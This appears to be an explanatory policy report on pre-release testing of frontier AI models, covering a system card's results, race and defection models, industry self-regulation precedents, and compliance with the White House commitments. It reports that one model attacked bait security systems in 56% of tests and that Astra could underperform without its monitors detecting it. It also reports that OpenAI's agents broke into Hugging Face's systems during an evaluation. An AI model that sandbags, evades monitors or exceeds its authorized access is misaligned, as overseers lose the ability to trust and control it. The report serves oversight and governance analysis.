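# Voluntary industry norms and minimum legal requirements for testing AI models before release

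## What is pre-deployment testing, and what could a law require of it?

Pre-deployment testing means checking an AI model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before its developer releases it to customers or the public. Most of it happens inside a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their testers look mainly for abilities that could contribute to large-scale deaths or damage, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. They also check how a model behaves when it works for hours without supervision.

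Until 2026, no American statute required companies to test AI models before release. Companies tested because their own written policies said they would and because they had promised governments they would. A California law, SB 53, has since made part of this practice a legal requirement, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. It is hard to say how much of the practice is now required, because "testing" covers several activities, and a company can do some without the others.

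### From the end of training to release

A frontier developer usually starts from its safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for, which results would concern it and how it would respond. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two levels of concern, High and Critical. A model that reaches either level needs stronger safeguards under the company's own rules.

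One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. The main record of its tests is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a report that a company publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results.

In biology, much of the testing consists of hard questions on which a model's score can be compared with a human score. One set holds 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, supplied by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores, and Astra scored about 56%. Developers train models to decline dangerous questions, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which came to 63%. Astra passed the threshold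 on three of four such sets by this more cautious measure, and OpenAI treated it as High. Astra fell short of the threshold for Critical on four tests of more advanced work, such as predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells.

Question sets are less useful for judging a model that is strong at hacking. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. They could watch but not help. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also compromised an operating-system kernel within 12 hours. Based on this and other evidence, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level.

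Tests of autonomy are more varied. For self-improvement, OpenAI asked Astra to find 41 real bugs that had taken up hours or days of its own researchers' time. Astra scored 78%, below the threshold for High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes a test of conduct, in which testers set very hard hacking exercises and left the surrounding security systems exposed as bait, to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing the exercise. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the bait in 56% of the tests that simulated the original exercise, while Astra never did.

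Testers also attack a model's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick the model into giving help that its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI uses other AI models to write jailbreaks in bulk. In its fixed test sets, half the prompts come from an attacking model that was not used in Astra's training. This gives some indication of whether Astra can resist unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one group of hacking-related jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

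Someone then has to decide whether to release the model. For Astra, OpenAI staff described the safeguards in an internal report, the company's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI published the card on launch day. It summarizes the internal report but leaves out details that might help attackers. OpenAI kept amending the card through September, in one case to correct scores from a misconfigured health test.

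The decision depends on judgement as well as percentages. OpenAI calls its lines "indicative", and it set those for its new biology tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It also describes its results as a lower bound, since better prompting or longer runs might reveal more ability. When testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without the company's monitors detecting it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card for Anthropic's newest models, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models had not reached its next biology threshold. But he complained that nobody could tell what higher number would have met it.

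### What testing costs, and who gains

The most visible burden of testing is delay. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, and that it was pausing internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI released Astra 27 days later. It used that time to build stronger protections as well as to test, so the 27 days overstate the delay caused by the tests alone. But a developer that looks for problems has to expect to find some, so the time spent fixing them should count as part of the burden of testing.

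Tests can also go wrong. During a hacking evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused certain training runs for two weeks, including some for Astra, while it made its infrastructure more secure.

Staff and computing time are harder to price. For its Mythos 5.2 model, Anthropic ran biology trials in which 32 participants worked with the model on tasks limited to 16 hours. If everyone used the full time, they worked about 500 hours in total, not counting the time needed to grade the results. OpenAI's browser trial allowed up to 64 AI agents to work at once over a total of 41 hours. Some of the expense continues after release. OpenAI now monitors Astra for unauthorized actions whenever the model uses tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost", and has warned customers that the checks will sometimes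 interrupt legitimate work.

Much of the benefit of testing goes to people who don't pay for it. The makers of the browser and the operating system received reports of flaws in their products, and anyone whose bank or hospital escapes an attack benefits even if they have never used the model. The developer also learns where its own systems are weak and may avoid a scandal or a lawsuit. But it pays nearly the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit, which is why it matters what its rivals do.

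A norm is a practice that most companies follow and expect of one another, with no legal penalty for dropping it. Publishing a system card at launch began as a norm. A defector is a company that gains time or money by dropping a practice its rivals keep. If a competitor with an equally capable model had skipped the tests and repairs in August 2026, it could have reached customers up to four weeks before Astra.

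A legal floor is the least that the law requires of every covered company, whatever the company has promised. It may be well below the industry norm. For example, if a state requires developers only to publish a policy, but every large developer also invites outside biologists to test its models, then publishing a policy is the floor, and the outside testing is a norm that any developer may abandon.

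### Five things a promise or a law may demand

Promises and statutes about testing differ mainly in which of the following they require. A company can meet one requirement and fail another, so it helps to distinguish them.

1. *Publish a policy.* The company must tell the public which risks it tests for and how it would respond. OpenAI did this voluntarily when it published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. An expert group advising California favored disclosure of this general kind, including of companies' assessments before release, as Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) recounts. Publication lets outsiders compare companies. On its own it does not oblige anyone to have a good policy, or to act on it.

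2. *Follow the policy.* Suppose a company's framework promises new biology tests for every much stronger model, and the company then releases such a model without them. It has published a policy and broken it. New York's law addresses this case: large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026). Illinois adds a yearly check by an independent auditor, who must confirm that the company complies with its own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. The weakness is that the company writes the standard. A vague framework is easy to follow.

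3. *Run specified tests.* Here somebody other than the developer chooses the test. A rule that every frontier developer must put SecureBio's 322 virology questions to each new model, whatever its own framework says, would be of this type. The White House has moved some way in this direction without compulsion. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that it had completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, though a month later the text was still not public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Writing such a rule is difficult. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewing a blueprint for federal legislation, objects that its severe-risk evaluations depend on methods that do not yet exist.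 Developers plainly have tests of their own, but a law would need ones that give comparable results across companies, and tests age quickly. OpenAI dropped two of its older hacking tests before Astra because models had come too close to the maximum score.

4. *Let outsiders test.* A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation, public or private, that tests a model or checks the developer's own tests. OpenAI gave Astra to SecureBio and to Irregular, a security company, before release. Irregular's findings show why a second opinion is worth having. Astra solved 86 of its 226 exercises in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, against 34 for the previous model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, a more modest picture than the one from OpenAI's own browser and kernel trials. Access of this sort is easily withdrawn while it stays voluntary.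 The American government had asked developers not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests them, before release, and reversed itself by October 2026, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). An audit like the one in Illinois is a different kind of check: an auditor could in principle confirm that a company followed its framework without running a single test on the model.

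5. *Hold back a model that fails.* All the other demands can be met by a company that finds a serious danger, reports it accurately and releases the model anyway. This one attaches a consequence to the result. Holding back need not mean shelving a model for good. OpenAI delayed Astra until it judged the safeguards adequate, and at first restricted its most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Anthropic released one model in two forms in September 2026: Claude Fable 5.1 for general use, with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser ones, for vetted users. In both cases the company decided for itself what counted as safe enough. A law that made this demand would have to say who decides, and by what standard.

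### Chronology

- July 2023: Leading AI companies pledge to the White House that they will test their models before release.
- May 2024: Companies from several countries make similar commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- September 2024: California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a stricter bill on the safety of the largest models.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which centers on disclosure by frontier developers.
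- December 19, 2025: New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
- January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- March 27, 2026: Hochul signs the final, amended version of the RAISE Act.
- July 6, 2026: Illinois becomes the third state with such a law, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report.
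- January 1, 2027: The New York and Illinois laws take effect.
- January 1, 2028: Illinois's framework and audit duties begin, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

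## Why can one company undercut a practice that nearly all the others follow?

Companies would tend to test too little even without rivals, since much of the benefit goes to other people. Competition makes this worse, because a company that skips testing can take customers from those that still test. Economists call this a collective action problem. Companies do better if all of them keep to a practice than if none do, but each can do better still by dropping it while the others continue.

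### Five labs and one defector

Suppose, using invented numbers, five labs each earn 100 from a new generation of models, and testing costs a lab 4. A lab that skips the tests reaches customers sooner and takes 2.5 in business from every lab that tests. Untested releases also go wrong more often, and the public blames the whole industry, so each untested release costs each of the five labs 3, including the lab responsible.

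If all five labs test, each ends up with 96. If one skips testing, it saves 4 and takes 2.5 from each of its four rivals, but loses 3 because its release damages the industry's reputation. It ends up with 107, a gain of 11, while the other four fall to 90.5. A second lab that skips also gains 11, going from 90.5 to 101.5. The gain is the same however many labs already skip. Each additional lab that skips has fewer testing labs to take business from, but it also stops losing business to those that already skip, and the two effects cancel out. If all five reason this way, each ends up with 85. No lab can then improve its position by testing alone, since it would earn 74.

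This is too gloomy as a description of the AI industry. The largest developers tested their models for years without a law forcing them to, which this account implies no company would do. Reputation may partly explain why. Suppose a lab that skips testing while its rivals test loses 15 because customers, staff and the press punish it. As skipping becomes ordinary, that loss shrinks by 5 for each other lab that already skips, until it reaches zero.

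| Other labs already skipping | Earnings if this lab tests | Earnings if it skips, before reputation | Gain from skipping | Loss of reputation | Expected penalty needed to keep it testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 107 | 11 | 15 | none |
| 1 | 90.5 | 101.5 | 11 | 10 | more than 1 |
| 2 | 85 | 96 | 11 | 5 | more than 6 |
| 3 | 79.5 | 90.5 | 11 | 0 | more than 11 |
| 4 | 74 | 85 | 11 | 0 | more than 11 |

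A lab no longer benefits from being the first to skip testing, since it would gain 11 and lose 15. But once one lab has skipped, the next would lose only 10 and come out 1 ahead, and the lab after that would come out 6 ahead. The same five labs with the same costs can therefore settle into either of two stable patterns, in which all of them test or none do. A single defection can end a norm that has held for years. The first defector may be a lab that misjudges its rivals, or one with no reputation for safety to lose, such as a newcomer whose customers care only about price.

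A lab may skip testing just because it fears that its rivals will. Suppose it has to decide before it knows whether its four rivals will all test or all skip. Compared with testing, skipping leaves it 4 units worse off if they test and 11 units better off if they skip. Skipping then has the higher expected payoff if the lab sees more than a 4 in 15 chance, or about 27%, that they will skip. A norm can therefore fail even when most companies still expect it to survive.

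### What a legal penalty has to achieve

A legal penalty works even on a company that doesn't care what people think of it. Its effect depends on the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. After one lab defects, the remaining labs would gain 11 and lose 10 by following it, so an expected penalty of more than 1 keeps them testing. If the defector has no reputation to lose, deterring it takes an expected penalty of more than 11.

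A weak law can therefore protect a norm without stopping the company that broke it. But with an expected penalty of 2, the norm survives only one defector, because once a second company defects, the others need an expected penalty of more than 6 to keep following it.

For a company with no reputation at stake, the general condition is:

*chance of detection × penalty > gain from skipping*

If the authorities catch one skipped test in four, the penalty must exceed 44 to deter a company that gains 11 by skipping. A skipped test counts as caught only if the authorities prove the case and collect the money, so the chance of being caught is lower than the chance that somebody notices. The gain from an early release also grows with a company's sales, so a law that caps its fines, as SB 53 does, may not deter the companies with the largest sales.

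The chance of detection depends heavily on what the company skips. A missing system card is obvious on launch day, but hardly anyone outside the company can tell that it ran its biology tests for three days instead of three weeks, or that it tested an earlier version of the model. A modest fine may therefore be enough to keep developers publishing system cards, but even a much larger one does little to improve the tests behind them.

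### What the race models assume and find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme contest, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. The model assigns each team a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds instead of causing a disaster.

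A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on what the paper calls enmity. At an enmity of 0, a rival's success is as good as the team's own, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

The paper then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Let *μ* be the maximum capability, *n* the number of teams, *e* the enmity between them and *s* the safety level that they all choose. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s × e* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability *1/n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

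*s = μ / (e × n)*

If the formula gives 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

If *μ* is 2, differences in skill can outweigh anything a team gains by skimping on safety. With five teams and full enmity, the formula gives a safety level of 0.4, and so a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity cuts that chance to 20%. With full enmity but only two teams, the chance is zero.

Surprisingly, the paper finds that the risk of disaster can rise as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* still at 2, its formulas give no risk when nobody knows any team's capability, 33% when each team knows its own, and 42% when everyone knows everyone's. In that last case, the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead, so a leader with a rival just behind it takes almost none. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, for example,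 it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

The model leaves out most of what might slow a race, including regulators and customers who care about safety. It also ends when one developer wins, whereas real developers release one AI system after another and can respond to what their rivals did last time.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time, start from ordinary commercial competition. They assume that being first to market brings at least a moderate advantage, though they concede that late entrants often do better. They also treat companies as caring only about profit. They don't believe this, but want to examine a bad case.

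Their game has two companies, each of which either keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety ("cooperates") or doesn't ("defects"). Let *p* be the probability that one company assigns to the other cooperating. It will cooperate if

*p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d*

Here *a* is what a company earns if both cooperate, *b* what it earns if it alone cooperates, *c* what it earns if it alone defects, and *d* what it earns if both defect. The paper derives five conditions that favor cooperation, one for each term. Companies cooperate more readily when they trust each other (a high *p*), when mutual cooperation pays well (a high *a*), when a company loses little by cooperating alone (a high *b*), when it gains little by defecting alone (a low *c*), and when everyone does badly if all defect (a low *d*). Fines reduce *c* and *d*. A promise can also change the payoffs by reducing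 what a company loses if a rival wins. The paper cites OpenAI's 2018 pledge to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

Drug companies also profit from being early to market, but they don't race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, lawsuits and customers already penalize drug companies for failures. On this view, AI companies have ordinary motives but lack the outside pressures that older industries have acquired.

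The paper argues that cooperation is more likely when companies interact repeatedly than in a single round of its game, because they can reward cooperation and retaliate against defection. It also warns that distrust leads to more distrust, and recommends some forgiveness so that one aberrant or misunderstood act doesn't make cooperation collapse. Misunderstanding is a danger with testing because two companies may disagree about whether a shortened test counts as defection.

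Armstrong and colleagues find that risk usually rises as rivals learn more about each other's capabilities, but Askell and colleagues want more openness so that companies can see that others are keeping their word. A system card shows rivals both that a company ran its tests and how far ahead or behind they are.

### Can customers, courts, insurers and staff make testing pay?

One counterargument is that a company with dangerous products will lose customers, lawsuits, insurance cover and staff, so testing is good business even without an industry agreement or law. In the five-lab example, each of these pressures would either reduce the gain of 11 or add to the loss of 15.

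Customers reward safety when they can tell which product is safe and when they would be the ones harmed by an unsafe one. A bank choosing between two models can find out which one leaks data, and will pay less for that model. It would struggle to learn whether either model could help a stranger make a pathogen, and it has little reason to pay extra to find out. Askell and colleagues make a similar point with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Drivers care about their own brakes, but bad brakes also endanger pedestrians, who had no part in the purchase.

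Courts can make a company pay for harm to strangers, but only if someone traces the harm to a particular model and, often, shows that the developer was careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which proposes documentation rules based on practice in fields such as nuclear energy and aviation software, argues that many AI companies' secrecy about testing makes liability hard to establish. A company also cannot pay more than it has, so once damages exceed that amount, a worse disaster costs it nothing extra. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, expects AI companies to discount the risk of catastrophe for this reason.

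Insurers could fill part of the gap by charging more to developers that don't test. Cybersecurity insurance is a close precedent, and Thomas finds its record mixed. After decades of failure, cyber insurers have recently reduced their clients' risks, largely by requiring familiar precautions such as multi-factor authentication and prompt software updates. They have had more trouble with new risks, because the data are private and soon out of date. Insurers may also be unable to cover the largest losses. According to Thomas, the entire pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single commercial aircraft.

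Staff know better than any outsider whether a test took place and how thorough it was. Because good researchers are scarce, their threats to leave can influence a lab, as long as they can move to a rival that tests more carefully. If every lab has cut back on testing, an employee who objects has no better lab to join. Thomas takes a run of resignations over safety at leading labs as a sign that competitive pressure was prevailing anyway.

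The reply therefore holds for harms that are fairly common, visible, traceable to one company and small enough for that company to pay for, such as a model leaking a client's files. The harms that led to tests for biological weapons and large-scale hacking mostly don't fit that description.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Chemical companies faced a version of this problem in the 1980s. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public blamed the whole industry. The share of people with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, created the Responsible Care program and required every member to join.

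The program had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. Under one code, companies had to keep reducing their waste but could decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. When researchers examined the program, the association had not expelled any company for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI companies' safety frameworks have worked in much the same way, with each company setting its own targets and reporting on itself.

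*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the program reduced pollution. It followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Some 130 of the companies belonged to the program in 1990, and 160 by 1996. The study used the toxic emissions that plants must report to the federal Environmental Protection Agency, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size and type.

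Dirtier companies were more likely to join the program. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their part of the industry. The difference was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation a year, but statistically significant. King and Lenox also found that non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the program began, while members' rose by about 2.

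When the researchers used a stricter method that considered only changes within each company, the members' shortfall was no longer statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence that the program failed to help than that it did harm. King and Lenox attributed the failure to opportunism, because a company could benefit from the program's good reputation without doing the work.

Companies chose whether to join, so any comparison between members and non-members is suspect. A company might join because it was struggling to cut its pollution, or because it was about to cut it anyway. In their working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argued that King and Lenox had not dealt with this problem adequately. They looked for influences that would push a company to join without affecting the plant being studied. For instance, if local pressure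 over a plant in New Jersey leads Dow Chemical to join, that pressure should have no direct effect on Dow's emissions in Louisiana.

The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reports a worse result for the program than the original study did. It covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the program. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of average reductions.

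Yet *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two researchers, estimated that membership in the program prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A different statistical method gave a smaller reduction, of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. One explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbors bear most of the harm from routine emissions. If so, companies followed the codes where they benefited. For AI, that would mean that voluntary testing is more dependable for faults that hurt the developer than for those that hurt other people.

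The program made third-party certification compulsory from 2005, but this did not obviously fix it. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents across 1,136 facilities. A certifier can only hold a company to the code's requirements, and the original codes set no emission levels. These results are a reason for caution about laws that rely on auditors to check a company against its own framework, but they don't show that audits are useless when the standard is demanding and failure has consequences.

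The comparison with AI is inexact. Responsible Care had well over 100 members, most of them unknown to the public, so a company that lagged behind could escape notice. Only a few companies train frontier models, and rivals and reporters look closely at each release. On the other hand, chemical plants had to report their emissions in pounds every year, which is how researchers discovered that the program wasn't working. AI developers have no common unit for reporting how dangerous their models are, so a failing norm could go unnoticed for longer. They also can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a chemical plant can cut its emissions after a bad year.

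### Why nuclear operators did better

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after a reactor core melted down at Three Mile Island in 1979. INPO inspects its members' plants and shares what it learns at each with the others. During the federal inquiry into the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, it was inspecting 104 reactors, run by 26 utilities, every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

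*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The chair of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gave the first in-depth account of this transformation. The title describes the utilities' position, since an accident at one plant could threaten them all. The oil spill inquiry applied the same reasoning to drilling, concluding that an industry's reputation can depend on "its lowest-performing members" (quoted in World Nuclear News, *Nuclear power a leader in safety*).

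The five-lab example helps explain why this shared interest was strong enough. Much of the gain from skipping tests came from the 2.5 that a lab took from each rival. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, note that government regulation limited economic competition between utilities, so a careless utility had few customers to win from a careful one. If the 2.5 is set to zero, the gain from skipping tests drops from 11 to 1. If the loss that each untested release imposes on everyone also rises from 3 to 5, a lab that skips tests ends up 1 worse off, even without a penalty.

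Federal law increased the shared loss further. The Price-Anderson Act, as the blog aashishreddy explains, requires every reactor operator to contribute to the bill after a major accident at another operator's plant. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to watch the others.

INPO also had the backing of the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessments of members, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. A utility that ignored INPO's criticism therefore risked losing permission to run its plant. The two bodies still work closely together, and jointly prepared the NRC's *Ninth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2022). Claims Journal (2010) reported that the co-chair of the oil spill inquiry, discussing a similar institute for drilling, said it would have to be in addition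 to strong federal regulation.

The evidence that INPO made reactors safer is less rigorous than the evidence on Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries nearly all companies tend to join such a program together, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. The NRC was also reviewing its own safety policy after the accident, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. But Camacho describes 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. An INPO executive put the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million, so some of what INPO asks of its members also saves them money.

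INPO now has trouble getting newcomers to join. Of nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors, Camacho found only one in INPO's program for suppliers. Another hoped to join within the year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully because the NRC hadn't settled how it would oversee very small reactors. Most of the new companies have never built a reactor, so they have no working fleet that another company's accident could shut down, and they haven't yet seen the savings that membership can bring.

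AI developers differ from the old utilities in three ways that affect whether companies keep to a shared practice. They compete for the same customers, so a company that cuts back on testing has much more to gain. They need no license to release a model in the United States, so no regulator has a power like the NRC's to close a plant. And INPO has had more than four decades to learn what a well-run reactor looks like, while AI developers have already had to discard tests that became too easy for their models.

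*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) takes a more favorable view, arguing from the record of aviation and nuclear power that voluntary bodies can do useful work on AI by drawing on companies' expertise and resources. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates work on risk, is the closest thing AI has to INPO. By Thomas's account, every major frontier lab except xAI belonged to it in April 2026. It cannot compel a company to join, and no regulator backs it. Thomas proposes that Congress make membership compulsory and give a federal agency the final say over the group's rules, as it did for American stockbrokers.

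## Did companies keep their White House and Seoul promises?

AI developers have made their main promises about testing to governments, first to the White House in 2023, then at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and in Paris in November 2026. None of the three sets of promises has its own penalty for breaking them. The largest developers kept much of what outsiders could check in the first two sets, but many smaller signers didn't. Outsiders have little evidence about whether developers have kept the most demanding promise, to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

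### The White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), contains eight commitments, two of which directly concern testing. The first commitment is to conduct internal and external red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Companies must draw on independent experts "for all major public releases of new models within scope". They must also give significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological risks; hacking; a model's use of tools and control of physical systems; its ability to copy itself; and societal risks such as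 discrimination. The sixth commitment is to publish a report on every significant new model in scope, including its safety evaluations and adversarial testing results.

In the other six, companies promised to share information about risks, protect their models' weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy), reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

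The White House promises do not cover every new model. The July version applied only to models more powerful than those then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explained in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*. A company whose models were no more powerful than GPT-4 could therefore release them untested without breaking its promise. The September version instead compares each new model with the company's own best, so it also applies to companies behind GPT-4. It still leaves out any model weaker than the company's best, such as a cheaper version for everyday use.

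Anyone could see a company break the sixth commitment by releasing a covered model without a report, or with a report that omits the results of adversarial testing. The first commitment is harder to check because the text sets no minimum number of testers or hours. A company could hire one outside expert for an afternoon and claim to have complied. The commitment to protect model weights is even harder to check, because nobody outside a company can see who has access to its files.

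The White House did not set up a system to check compliance. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, has sometimes treated broken public promises as deception and might do so here. The companies intend the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text does not specify whether a state law such as SB 53 would end them.

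### Sixteen companies and thirty criteria

Such loosely worded promises are hard to score. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria, each using the White House's own wording. They gathered what the 16 companies had published by December 31, 2024, partly with an AI search engine, and ignored leaks and press reports. For criteria that depended on a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had met the criterion.

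Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and criterion using the same rubric. They agreed on 363 of them, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments. A company could therefore sincerely believe it had kept a promise that a critic believed it had broken.

The average score was 52%, though the paper gives it as 53% or 54% elsewhere. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest (13%).

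| Commitment | Number of criteria | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 50% |
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |

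The 92% for labelling is misleading, because many companies got full marks by default for having no flagship model that produces audio or images. The eight companies that make such models averaged 84%.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights. Eleven scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points out of three. One passage of the published paper gives the average score as 22.9%, which is the result if Palantir gets all three points by default because it doesn't develop frontier models. One of the tables in the longer version scores Palantir this way.

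### The scores for testing

The 35% score for red-teaming combines three criteria. Seven companies earned the point for internal testing, eight for external testing, and two for covering every risk on the White House's list.

| Companies | Internal testing | External testing | All listed risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | yes | yes | yes |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia | yes | yes | no |
| Amazon, Microsoft | yes | no | no |
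| Cohere, Scale AI, Stability AI | no | yes | no |
| Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce | no | no | no |

In the longer version of the paper, Wang and colleagues give a reason for each score. At least four of the six companies with no points for testing had described some red-teaming. Adobe tested its image generator, Firefly, but didn't specify which risks it looked for, and neither did Apple in its technical report. IBM hired an outside company and Inflection hired outside experts, but neither explained what the testers did. Google lost the third point because its account of red-teaming left out the model's use of tools, and Microsoft lost it because its testing framework left out self-replication.

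Other points were easy to earn. Cohere and Nvidia got theirs for external testing by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge in 2023. The commitment was to bring in outside experts for every major release, but both companies' flagship models came out in 2024, so the event can't have tested them.

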